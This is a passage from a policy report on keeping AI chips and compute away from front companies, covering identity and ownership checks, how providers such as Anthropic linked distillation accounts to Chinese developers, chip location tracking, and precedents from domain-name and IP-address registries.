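| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |

Governments had tightened their ownership rules in the meantime, but providers did not become stricter. The researchers drew only tentative conclusions from the small deterioration because they had searched for providers differently the second time and some firms had left the industry. The results still give an AI registry good reason not to assume that whoever formed a company identified its founder, so the registry has to identify the founder itself.

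### The person who signs

The usual way to identify someone online is to compare a passport or other photo document with a live picture, which costs little. Maples Group's *Streamlining Companies House ID Verification* (2026) claims that its own check takes under ten minutes on a smartphone. It also complains that the British government's free alternative can be slow, but Maples sells the competing service, which is reason for some caution about that complaint.

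The United Kingdom now applies such checks to its whole company register. Until recently, the registrar, Companies House, accepted what people entered. Findley and colleagues note that one listed owner was a Mr Jesus Christ, living in "Heaven". Since 18 November 2025, new directors and "people with significant control", the British term for beneficial owners, have had to prove their identity. Existing ones had a year to do so.

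By 11 November 2026, 88.1 percent of companies had met the requirements tied to their annual filing, according to ABC Money's *About 90% of live companies complete Companies House identity checks* (2026). Companies House had verified the holders of 12.18 million positions, or 83 percent of those on the register. Biometric Update's *UK Companies House reaches 90% digital ID compliance after first year* (2026) notes that one person may hold several positions. The checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal data. Separately, Companies House reported that better detection had stopped over 2,700 suspicious incorporations.

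Each verified person gets a personal code to use for every position they hold. The code links companies that share a director, even if the companies' names and addresses differ. An AI registry with access to these links could spot an applicant that multiplies an allowance through several companies.

The first three directors convicted of acting without verification, in September 2026, were fined only £80 to £307. Mondaq's *UK Companies House Warns Directors To Verify Identities After First Prosecutions* (2026) reports that two had not verified themselves and the third had let an unverified colleague act. None had used a false identity, so their cases are weak evidence of how well the system catches fraud. Mondaq's *Company Law* (2026) reports that Companies House has also postponed until at least November 2027 its checks on people who file documents for a company.

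Biometric Update's *UK Companies House claims early success in IDV process, corporate records cleanup* reports that British verification relies mainly on selfies, although an authorised agent can check someone in person or by video call. A forger can fake the document, the selfie or both. In November 2024 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) warned banks that criminals were using AI-generated images, including fake identity documents, to get past identity checks. Reading the chip in a passport makes an altered document easier to detect, but does not prove that the face on camera is live. The British figures count completed checks, so they cannot be used to estimate how many false identities got through.

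A front company may not need a false identity. It can use a nominee, a real person who acts as director or shareholder on someone else's behalf and who can present a genuine passport and pass every identity check. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) reports that in email experiments from 2019 to 2021, 14 percent of providers willing to do business offered some kind of nominee service without being asked. Providers often combine a nominee director with a power of attorney, which lets the hidden principal act for the company.

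Most nominee arrangements are legal and harmless. For example, an investor may appoint a nominee director to look after its interests. But Nielson and Sharman also describe British shell companies, with Cypriot nominees, that were connected with the 2020 explosion in Beirut's harbour. Company law often does not distinguish a nominee from any other director, and a friend or relative may serve without a written agreement. The Malaysian data centre could ask the Singapore company to declare nominees and disclose powers of attorney. It could also interview the director, which would take about an hour. A director who cannot explain what the 1,000 chips are for may not be the person making the decisions, though someone can prepare a nominee for the interview.

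### Adding up ownership

After the registry identifies who signs for the applicant, it has to work out who owns the applicant. The applicant usually supplies a chart of its shareholders. A small company can document this in a few minutes, but a group with foreign holding companies may need weeks. The registry can reach different conclusions about ownership from the same chart, depending on which test it applies.

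Suppose P owns 60 percent of company A, and A owns 60 percent of company B, the applicant. Multiplying the shares gives P 36 percent of B, which is a fair measure of P's claim on B's profits but understates P's power over B. P can outvote A's other shareholders and so decide how A votes in B, and A can outvote B's other shareholders. A registry that tests for majority control at each link would therefore find that P controls B.

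Under a 25 percent disclosure threshold, P would be disclosed either way. If B also owns 60 percent of a company C, P's multiplied share of C falls to 21.6 percent. P would then avoid disclosure under a rule that used multiplication alone, while still controlling C. With 51 percent at each of the three links, the multiplied share would be only 13 percent.

The majority test can also miss a controller. If P held 40 percent of A, hundreds of small investors held the rest, and A owned all of B, P would not have a majority of A. Yet P could probably control A, since small investors rarely vote together. Multiplying the stakes gives P 40 percent of B, enough to require disclosure at a 25 percent threshold. A registry can apply both tests to the same ownership chart with almost no extra work.

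If three people who act together each own 17 percent of the applicant and a founder owns the other 49 percent, the form names only the founder, because none of the three reaches the 25 percent threshold. Yet together they hold 51 percent and can outvote the founder on ordinary decisions. British law treats people who have agreed to exercise their votes jointly as if each held the combined stake. All three would therefore have to appear on the form, provided they disclosed the agreement or someone discovered it.

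A lower threshold helps only partly. At 10 percent the registry would see all three names, but six people with 9 percent each would hold 54 percent without being disclosed. For a private company with few shareholders, the registry might as well ask for the complete list. It would still have to look for signs that shareholders are coordinating, such as a shared address or source of money.

Anti-money-laundering rules mostly use ownership thresholds around 25 percent because they are meant to identify people. Sanctions and export controls use 50 percent because their restrictions apply automatically, without case-by-case judgment. Mondaq's *FinCEN Finalizes BOI Reporting Rule* explains that the US definition of a beneficial owner combines the lower threshold with a test of "substantial control". The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers financial sanctions, uses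 50 percent, as does the rule on affiliates of listed companies that BIS issued in September 2025. BIS chose the figure to match Treasury practice, according to the Federal Register (2025).

| Test | P, 60% of A; A, 60% of B | Three allies with 17% each |
|---|---|---|
| Individual stake of 25%, multiplied along the chain | P appears, with 36% | None appears |
| Individual stake of 50%, multiplied along the chain | P does not appear | None appears |
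| Majority at each link | B is attributed to P | No single controller |
| Substantial control | P should appear | Depends on evidence of their agreement |
| BIS affiliates rule | B is covered if P is a listed company | Covered if all three are listed companies |

### The affiliates rule

BIS's Entity List traditionally covered only the companies named on it. A legally separate subsidiary could buy items that its listed parent could not, unless another rule applied. The affiliates rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties directly or indirectly own a stake of 50 percent or more.

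In its notice of November 2025, BIS (2025) counts stakes held by listed companies and by unlisted companies that are themselves restricted because of their owners. The first ownership example therefore requires no multiplication. If P is listed, A is restricted because P owns 60 percent of it. B is then restricted too, because A owns 60 percent of it, although multiplying the two stakes gives P only 36 percent of B.

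The rule also adds together the stakes of different listed parties, even if they have no agreement with each other. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two Entity List companies with 30 and 20 percent, which together reach the threshold. In the second ownership example, the applicant would be restricted if all three companies with 17 percent were listed, since they would hold 51 percent together, but not if only two were listed, since they would hold 34 percent.

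Ownership alone decides whether the rule applies. If a company on the Entity List holds 45 percent of another company's shares, the rule does not cover that second company, even if the shareholder can appoint most of its board. National Law Review advises closer scrutiny in such cases. The rule also excludes US companies, even those wholly owned by a company on the list. It would therefore not cover Aivres, Inspur's Californian subsidiary, even though Inspur Group is on the list.

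An exporter that knows a listed company owns part of a buyer, but not how much, would have to find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If several listed companies own the buyer, the sale would be subject to the strictest restriction on any of them, even if the company under that restriction has the smallest stake.

None of this is in force. BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare earth exports. On 9 November 2026, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor changed the rule, so the restrictions will return when the suspension expires unless BIS acts again. The licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies with a Chinese ultimate parent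 does not depend on this rule.

### What ownership registers add

A registry could avoid relying on the applicant's own ownership chart if a public authority kept reliable records of owners. Britain publishes the names of people with significant control over companies in a free, searchable register. Since the new identity checks began, the person named on the register is much more likely to exist and to have agreed to appear there. But Companies House verifies only who that person is, not whether someone else controls the company through them. A nominee willing to lie about ownership can pass the checks with a real passport.

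The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to deal with anonymous shell companies, and tens of millions of companies had to start reporting their beneficial owners to FinCEN in 2024. An interim rule exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, and the exemption became permanent on 14 August 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only certain foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, and only about owners who are not US persons. FinCEN says it will delete the information US persons had already provided.

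FinCEN justified the change by citing privacy, the burden on businesses, and investigators' ability to get the information elsewhere. The change has limited practical effect on chip suppliers, because the database was never open to the public. Investigators lose more, because the exemption depends on where a company was formed, so a foreign owner can set up a Texas company without reporting to FinCEN. National Law Review's *FinCEN Finalizes Corporate Transparency Act Rollback* (2026) expects further lawsuits over the rule and notes that banks must still do their own ownership checks.

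An American parent company can exempt a recipient from the five-country licence requirement of November 2026, but the federal government no longer collects the names of such a company's owners. Suppliers will have to get those names from the customer.

### Premises and staff

A visit to the listed address can reveal that a company exists only on paper, as it did with New Matrix's empty office. For the Malaysian data centre, sending someone to Singapore might take a day and cost a few hundred dollars, which is trivial for an order of 1,000 chips but would be much harder to justify for a start-up that wants eight. A video tour would be cheaper but easier to fake.

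Visits can mislead in both directions, as Maginfra's deserted office and Company-1's alleged replicas showed. A small AI developer may also legitimately have no office, if its engineers work from home and its computers are in someone else's data centre.

Staff are better evidence because they can answer questions. A registry could interview the engineers who will use the chips and check whether they have worked on comparable systems. It should also compare names across applications, in case several nominal entities list the same engineers. A front with real employees would pass these checks, and the employees may not know who the principal is.

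### Tax, payroll and bank records

Tax and payroll records show whether a company has been operating over time. An applicant can rent an office for an afternoon, but it has to pay wages and the taxes on them every month to build a payroll history. The records are most trustworthy if the registry gets them directly from the tax authority, but this usually requires the applicant's consent and may take days or weeks. Copies from the applicant are quicker to get but easier to alter.

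A principal placing a large enough order can afford a real payroll. Employing ten people at a nominal company for $5,000 a month each would cost $600,000 a year, less than half of one percent of the $160.8 million that Hao Global agreed to pay for its chips. The check would therefore deter someone who wants a small free allowance much more than someone planning to divert thousands of chips. It also works poorly for a genuine company in its first months, which has no returns to show.

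A business bank account may not be good evidence of who controls an applicant, even though banks have to identify their customers and look harder at risky ones. For *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) formed shell companies and used them to ask banks around the world for accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless. Banks offered their services to the two groups about equally often and identified the owners about equally well. Larger sums of money made little difference. Findley and colleagues think the banks may have followed fixed routines.

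A bank account still has some value as evidence, because it shows that a bank accepted the company, and the account statements record actual payments. But the data centre should not treat the bank's acceptance as proof that someone has investigated the Singapore company's owners. FATF's executive secretary complained in 2019 that banks' checks too often became a "tick-box process".

### Track record

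Previous customers, published research and completed projects can show that an applicant has done similar work. References take a few days to check, or longer if the customers are abroad. The registry should choose some of the referees itself, because an applicant can supply friendly ones, including other companies with the same owner.

A track record belongs to people as much as to a company. If the founders of the Singapore company previously trained models at a university, the data centre can confirm that even though the company is new. A buyer can also take over an established company and keep its name while replacing everyone who earned its reputation, so recent changes of owner, director or business are worth checking alongside the history. Such changes alone are only a reason to ask questions.

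### Stated purpose

A registry can ask what the applicant wants to do with the compute and check whether the amount requested fits that use. The Singapore company's request for 1,000 H100s might make sense for training a large model, but hardly for running a customer-service chatbot with a few hundred users. If the registry employs an engineer, that person could assess such a plan in an hour or two.

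The comparison exposes careless applicants, such as an estate agent that orders data-centre chips. A well-advised front can pass by describing a plausible project and asking for a suitable number of chips. The project may be real, if the principal intends to carry it out through the front.

A written statement of purpose can still be useful after a registry has admitted a false applicant. Singapore's prosecutors have built their cases on alleged lies of this kind, and prosecutors would have less evidence if a registry didn't require a statement. The provider can also compare the statement with the customer's later use.

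### Source of funds

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the Singapore company's order would cost $1.44 million for 30 days. If the company has no revenue and its founders have modest savings, the money must come from an investor, a lender or a customer. The registry can ask for the investment agreement or the bank statements behind the first payment, which may reveal a principal who is not listed in the share register.

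Prosecutors, who could demand bank records, traced transfers linked to China in the Hao Global and Janford cases. A supplier sees only the paying account and whatever the customer chooses to provide. A principal can route money through other companies or record it as an advance payment for services. Genuine cloud resellers also take advance payments, so the registry would need to see the contract and identify the paying customer.

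Tracing funds through several countries can take weeks and may require an outside accountant. A registry can limit the work by first comparing who pays with who owns the applicant. Suppose a Singapore company rents chips from a data centre, and a Hong Kong company that owns no shares in it pays for the first month. The data centre can ask how the two companies are related. If the payment was an ordinary loan, the data centre can ask for the loan agreement and check whether it gives the lender a say in how the chips are used.

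## What can be detected only after access is granted?

A registry can learn about an applicant's past and its stated plans from loan agreements, payrolls and interviews. Suppose the Singapore company passes every check and the data centre rents it 1,000 H100s. If the company then gives an undisclosed principal in China access to them, the first evidence may come from how the chips are used. An honest applicant can also change after it is registered, for instance because its founders sell the company.

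### Signs of a hidden user

The Singapore company said it would train a model for 30 days, so the data centre's operator expects about 1,000 chips to be busy for roughly that long. If the company instead uses the chips to answer queries from thousands of people, or asks for 2,000 more in its second week, its use no longer matches what it said in its application. Start-ups often change their plans, so a mismatch is a reason to ask the company questions rather than close its account.

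Several accounts may also behave as if one customer controlled them. They may be active at the same hours, send nearly identical requests, or share a payment card, internet address or server. One may start up whenever another stops. A reseller, by contrast, tends to have many unrelated users behind a single account. A software company that builds its product on a hosted model does too, so the provider has to know what the contract allows to tell them apart.

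Any of these signals will also flag genuine customers. Suppose a provider has 100,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to one hidden customer, and a signal flags 90 percent of those and 1 percent of the rest. The provider would flag 90 accounts correctly and 999 wrongly. If it required a second, independent and equally accurate signal to flag the same account, it would flag 81 correctly and about 10 wrongly. In practice, signals are seldom fully independent. Researchers at one university, for example, may share both internet addresses and a payment account.

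### What each supplier can see

A chip seller knows who ordered, who paid and where the goods went. After delivery it learns little unless the customer asks for repairs, the chips send back data or someone visits. The National Law Review nevertheless advises suppliers to consider whether their procedures would identify a change of use after delivery, which can create a new licence requirement under the November 2026 rule.

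A cloud provider sees how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A model provider can see each customer's requests if the contract allows it.

| Signal | Chip seller | Cloud provider | Model provider | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use does not fit the stated purpose or size | Rarely, after delivery | Chip-hours, broad type of work | Number and content of requests | Original application, usage totals |
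| Several accounts behave as one | Similar orders | Timing and type of work | Timing and wording of requests | Activity logs for all the accounts |
| Shared payment or infrastructure | Payer, delivery address | Payer, internet addresses | Payer, internet addresses | Billing and login records |
| Resale | Chips missing or moved | Many users behind one customer | Many unrelated users or topics | Login or request logs |
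| Change of owner | Only by checking again | Only by checking again | Only by checking again | Earlier ownership file |

Suppose a model provider closes an account in January and the same customer returns under another name in April. The provider can recognise the pattern only if it kept some record from January. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, so it would normally have deleted them by April, though billing records tend to last longer. A provider could instead keep a short summary of how a closed account behaved, which would intrude less on customers than storing their requests. If a customer has opted out of all retention, the provider has to examine requests as they arrive or rely on the counts and times in its billing records.

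### How Anthropic linked accounts to companies

To attribute fraudulent accounts to a company, a model provider has to show that the accounts belong together and then find out who is behind them. These steps need different evidence.

In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic reports synchronised traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods. It took these as signs that someone was spreading work across accounts to increase output and avoid detection. Such signals can show that the accounts form a group, but a reseller's network might produce the same signals for any customer. Anthropic says it used request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek.

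Metadata also matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot AI. Moonshot used several types of account and different routes to the model, which made it harder for Anthropic to recognise the accounts as one operation. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, and compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

A match with named employees is much stronger evidence than a match with a product schedule, because AI developers release models so often that the timing could fit several developers. Anthropic also saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of release. Many ordinary customers try a new model on its first day, so this would be weak evidence about accounts that Anthropic had not already linked.

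The content of the requests also mattered, but only when many were viewed together. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which any business might do. Anthropic regards such a prompt as suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A reviewer who looked at one account at a time could easily miss the pattern.

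Anthropic says unnamed "industry partners" observed the same actors and behaviour on their own platforms. It says they supported its findings "in some cases", without specifying which of the three. Outsiders can therefore judge whether the method makes sense but cannot check the result.

### Recognising a training run

Cloud providers usually have no reason to read a customer's code, and many customers would object if they did. Heim and colleagues therefore proposed that providers classify workloads from billing records and basic technical data. A large training run typically keeps many chips busy and exchanging data for weeks, whereas the load on a finished model rises and falls with user demand. If the Singapore company had said it would run a chatbot, a month of steady load on 1,000 chips exchanging data would contradict that claim.

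This kind of classification is coarse. It may show that a customer is training a large model, but not for whom. It might also be too coarse to apply the exclusion that lets data centres provide unlimited computing power for commercial recommender systems, because the provider would have to distinguish training a recommender from training a language model.

Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" could eventually let customers prove finer details, such as the type of training data they used. The customer's program would run in a protected part of the hardware, which would produce a cryptographic proof of particular facts about the work without exposing the data. This would need further research, as would making classification robust against customers who try to disguise their work, which Heim and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

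Providers could limit the intrusion by classifying workloads only for customers who exceed a high compute threshold. But foreign governments may still hesitate to buy computing power from American companies that monitor workloads for US regulators. Heim and colleagues also warn that developers could move to countries with less oversight, so they consider adoption by several countries essential.

### Warning other providers

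A single provider often sees only part of a customer's activity. The networks Anthropic describes spread their traffic across Anthropic's own service and the cloud platforms that also offer Claude. Likewise, the Chinese developer that rents 3,000 H100s at four unlinked sites gives its real name at each one, but no single operator sees all the chips.

Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. These might include the internet addresses or payment details behind a group of accounts it has closed. Another provider could search its own records for them without receiving any customer's requests. But internet addresses and payment details can be personal data, so privacy law may restrict what a company shares and how long the recipient keeps it.

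Competition law also limits the warnings that compute providers can exchange, because they are rivals. If they told each other how much compute a customer buys or at what price, they could use the information to avoid competing for that customer. An agreement not to serve a particular company could amount to a boycott. Egan and Heim recommended in 2023 that the US government publish guidance on how antitrust law applies to information sharing between compute providers. Without such guidance, a cautious company might share less than the law permits.

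Providers would probably face less legal risk if they shared only evidence of misuse, left out prices and volumes, and each decided independently what to do. Independent decisions also protect customers from mistakes. If every provider automatically closed an account after a warning, one false match could cut a genuine developer off from the whole market.

### Locating chips

A chip seller has no stream of requests to monitor, so it needs another way to learn whether its products are still where they should be. In December 2025 Nvidia described an optional monitoring service for data centres, later named Fleet Intelligence. Customers install open-source software on their servers, and the software sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI to use the service, so that they can show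 the Commerce Department which chips they have and where. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the location check uses server data and the time messages take to travel. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip replies to a computer in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the round trip cannot have exceeded 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of where the chip is, because a busy network also causes delays.

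The software can also confirm cryptographically that a chip is genuine, but only for the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H100 and H200 belong to the older Hopper generation, which the service can monitor but not authenticate in this way. The article also notes that a chip's location does not establish who uses it. The Singapore company's 1,000 H100s could stay in Malaysia and pass every location check while a developer in Beijing was their only user.

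*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they are permitted to be. An inspector can test a random sample instead of every machine. If 100 of a customer's 1,000 chips are missing or fake, testing 30 at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. If only ten are missing or fake, the chance falls to about a quarter, and the inspector would have to test roughly 260 chips to reach 95 percent. At Company-1, testing a few servers would probably have exposed the alleged replicas.

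*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, like nuclear inspections, because otherwise the customer can prepare. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the allegation that a broker helped set up replicas before a government inspection at Company-1 supports the argument.

### Is chip tracking required by law?

As of 3 December 2026, no US statute required location checks for chips. Nvidia's requirement is company policy. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the policy or what happens to providers that refuse.

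The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It would require chipmakers to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, an option Congress was still considering on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The head of an advocacy group told Marketplace there was up to a 65 percent chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would pass.

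Even if the bill passes, it may not require every chip to report its location. The draft would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The committee text that Rehman quotes gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and lets the Secretary demand only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day of enactment.

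That wording gives the industry a reason to dispute feasibility. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes it harder to argue that no form of location check is feasible. However, software that a customer installs is easier to provide than a mechanism that works without the customer's cooperation.

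The committee text covers chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. Hao Global bought its chips as an American customer and exported them under false pretences. If chipmakers fitted a tracking mechanism only to declared exports, chips bought this way would not have one.

### Checking again and limiting new customers

Suppose the Singapore company's founders sell 60 percent of it to a Shenzhen company in its fourth month. The same engineers may continue the same work, leaving the usage data unchanged. The data centre's operator will find out only if the contract requires the company to report the sale and it does, or if somebody rechecks the ownership. With annual checks and sales spread evenly over the year, a change of owner would go unnoticed for six months on average. Quarterly checks would cut this to six weeks. The operator can also check whenever it sees a new payer,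 a new director or a much larger order.

The data centre would then have to treat the company as restricted. Its 1,000 H100s exceed the 12-million limit, so the data centre would need authorisation to go on providing them. A registry can sometimes allow partial access instead. If the site were large enough and had no other restricted customers, the data centre could reduce the company's allocation to 757 H100s and continue without authorisation.

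OpenAI has taken this approach with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. From September 2026, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. Those who don't comply can still use ChatGPT, but only with standard model access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. A passkey makes it much harder for a thief to take over a verified account, but it doesn't show that the member is still doing the security work that qualified them for access.

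A supplier can also limit how much computing is diverted before it notices by giving every new customer fewer chips at first. If it notices after 14 days, a principal that had 1,000 chips from the start would have had 14,000 chip-days of computing, compared with 1,400 if a 30-day probation period had limited it to 100 chips. The limit has to apply jointly to linked new customers, or ten new companies could have 1,000 chips between them. The limit also doesn't prevent misuse that begins after the probation period.

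When the evidence is serious but incomplete, a supplier can suspend an account and ask for an explanation. This stops further use but keeps the customer's data in case the suspicion is wrong. But even a week's suspension can be expensive for a developer in the middle of a training run, so the supplier needs stronger grounds than a single flag.

### Closing a whole group

If a registry closes only the entity it has exposed, the splitter's other entities can keep operating. In the earlier calculation, a splitter with twenty entities could then expect 19 allowances, compared with about seven if exposing one entity closed them all.

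A registry can revoke a whole group's access only if it knows who belongs to the group. Ownership documents may show this for companies that disclose a common parent. Shared addresses and similar patterns of use are weaker evidence, because unrelated start-ups may rent desks in the same building or buy access from the same reseller. Anthropic would have cut off unrelated customers when it closed the network that mixed their requests with distillation requests, and some of those customers may not have known that they were using fraudulent accounts. A registry could suspend the whole group while it investigates, then permanently exclude only the entities it can tie to the same principal.

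### What revocation cannot undo

A provider can end a customer's use of rented compute or a hosted model by closing its account, without the customer's cooperation, but the customer keeps whatever it already has. Developers usually save copies of an unfinished model during training, so a customer cut off on day 20 of a 30-day run may be able to continue elsewhere from a recent copy. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training, but closing accounts could not retrieve the answers MiniMax had already collected. Anthropic says it is therefore also developing safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for training another model without making them worse for legitimate customers.

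Shipped chips are harder still to deal with, because the new holder can keep using them for years. Nvidia says its chips contain no kill switch. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that if the monitoring service located smuggled chips in China, the company could not turn them off, though the data might help it work out how they got there. Nvidia could then refuse support and stop selling to the buyer, and prosecutors could pursue anyone within their reach.

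## What happened when other sectors gave scarce access to each registered entity?

The rules on AI access are too new to show which remedies against nominal entities work. Other registries have dealt with the problem for much longer, and a few have counted applicants before and after changing their rules. In the markets for internet domain names, internet addresses, US work visas and radio spectrum, each registered entity could at some point get a scarce good, a better chance of getting one, or a discount on one. Businesses responded by registering or backing more entities.

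### Domain names

When the owner of a .com domain name stops paying for it, the name eventually becomes available, and the first registrar to request it gets it. Only registrars, which are companies accredited by the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), the non-profit that oversees the domain name system, can send these requests. Verisign, which runs the .com registry, deletes expired names in a daily session that lasts up to an hour. "Drop-catch" services take orders from customers who want particular names, and flood Verisign with requests during the session. Each accreditation allows only a limited rate of requests, so a service with more accreditations can send requests faster.

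*Game of Registrars* (Lauinger, Chaabane and colleagues, 2017) found that three drop-catch services held about 75 percent of all registrar accreditations in February 2017. DropCatch had 1,252, Pheenix 498 and SnapNames 466. Yet drop-catching accounted for at most 9.5 percent of new .com registrations. GoDaddy, with fewer than ten accreditations, registered the most names.

Each accreditation cost a little over $4,000 a year in fees. DropCatch caught an average of 2,773 .com names a day in early 2017 and charged at least $59 for each, compared with about $15 for an ordinary registration. Lauinger and colleagues estimated that the names DropCatch sold without an auction brought in $162,000 a day, against at least $13,700 in accreditation fees. That is about $129 in revenue and $11 in fees per accreditation per day.

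More accreditations did not guarantee more names. In one week of 2017, DropCatch and SnapNames each re-registered about 16 .com names per accreditation on the day Verisign deleted them. Pheenix, which had recently added 300 accreditations, re-registered fewer than one per accreditation.

The researchers treated registrars as belonging together if they shared a contact email address or phone number, or if their names differed only by a number. More than 1,200 companies were called "DropCatch.com" followed by a number and "LLC". Pheenix gave its companies more varied names, including Charlemagne 888 and Napoleon Bonaparte, but listed the same contact details for them. The researchers thought they had probably undercounted, because some independent registrars reportedly lend their access to a drop-catch service for the session.

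ICANN accepts these companies, so fees are the main limit on their number. In July 2017, there were 2,989 accredited registrars, and ICANN expected to lose about 250 a quarter from that October until the following summer, according to CircleID's *Over 750 Domain Name Registrars Expected to Shut Down* (2017). Any decline has since reversed. Murphy (2026), in *DropCatch acquires 300 more registrars*, counts 3,323 registrars, almost 47 percent of them under the DropCatch brand. At 2017 fee rates, the 300 new companies would cost at least $1.2 million a year.

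ICANN had more success against a different practice. Registrars can cancel a new registration for free within five days, and speculators used this to register names, measure their traffic and return most of them. ICANN began penalising registrars for excessive cancellations in 2008 and 2009, and the practice declined by 99.7 percent. The penalty targeted the unwanted behaviour, but ICANN still set the limit on cancellations per registrar, so a service with hundreds of registrars can cancel many names without exceeding it. In 2017, SnapNames accounted for over 98 percent of the remaining cancellations among drop-catch names, though these affected only about 2 percent of such names in .com.

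An AI company that limits how many requests each organisation may send to a hosted model creates much the same incentive. It could also compare contact details, as Lauinger and colleagues did, but that method worked partly because DropCatch had no reason to disguise its companies, and a developer barred from the model would have a reason. Compute also differs from domain names because a cloud provider can divide it, giving each of ten customers some of the chip-hours they need, whereas only one service can catch a given name, so the services have to race.

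### Invented companies at ARIN

The American Registry for Internet Numbers (ARIN) assigns internet addresses in North America to companies that meet its criteria. Addresses in the older numbering system, IPv4, have run short, and companies trade them.

Amir Golestan ran Micfo, a web-hosting company in Charleston, South Carolina. Charleston Business reports that between February 2014 and May 2019 he created ten companies, which he called "Channel Partners", and used them to request IP addresses. ARIN's *Micfo’s Amir Golestan Sentenced to 5 Years in Federal Prison* (2023) describes the companies as "legally registered but non-existent". Prosecutors quoted by ARIN (2021) said that Golestan and Micfo also invented officers and built misleading websites for the companies.

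Micfo obtained about 757,760 addresses this way, which prosecutors valued at between $9.9 million and $14.4 million. It averaged about 76,000 addresses per invented company, worth at least $985,000. Golestan resold addresses through the same companies, often to spammers, according to iTnews' *IP address fraud gets Micfo boss a five-year sentence*.

ARIN acted before prosecutors did, telling Micfo that it intended to revoke 735,000 addresses. Micfo sued to stop the revocation. Krebs on Security's *Tech CEO Pleads to Wire Fraud in IP Address Scheme* (2021) recounts that Micfo agreed in arbitration to return most of the addresses it had not already sold. The dispute caught the attention of federal prosecutors, who charged Golestan with 20 counts of wire fraud in May 2019. He pleaded guilty in November 2021, after his trial had begun, and was sentenced to five years in prison in October 2023,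 more than nine years after he created the first of the companies.

The case resembles the alleged use of front companies to buy chips. But ARIN could recover many of the addresses it had lost, because the right to use an address depends largely on an entry in ARIN's own records. Closing an AI customer's account does not recover a model the customer has already trained or answers it has already copied.

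### Extra accounts at RIPE

The RIPE NCC does the same job as ARIN in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia. Its members hold registry accounts, and for years it let a member open more than one, for instance after a merger. Schmidt, who manages registration services there, reports in *Multiple LIR Accounts* that about 100 to 150 extra accounts existed.

In September 2012 the RIPE NCC reached its last large block of IPv4 addresses. From then on, each account could receive one final set of 1,024 addresses, whether or not its holder needed them. The rule treated each account as one organisation. US prosecutors in the Micfo case valued addresses at $13 to $19 each, which would make a set worth roughly $13,000 to $19,000. Once a set was worth more than it cost to open and keep an account, members could make money by opening more. Schmidt stresses that this did not break the rules.

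RIPE members first tried a waiting period, which from July 2015 required a member to hold new addresses for 24 months before transferring them. Before that, members could open an account, collect the addresses, transfer them and close the account almost at once, so many extra accounts never appeared in the annual totals. The waiting period clearly did not stop members from opening extra accounts. The number of open accounts rose after the change, but partly because members had to keep them open longer, so the increase doesn't show that the waiting period made the problem worse.

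In November 2015 the RIPE NCC's board suspended the opening of extra accounts. Members voted to allow them again in May 2016 because, according to RIPE Labs' *IPv4 Allocations*, applicants had created many new legal entities during the ban solely to collect another set of addresses, and merged them straight afterwards. The RIPE NCC could no longer easily establish who held the addresses. Each new entity was also a separate member with its own vote, so the ban could have affected how the organisation was run.

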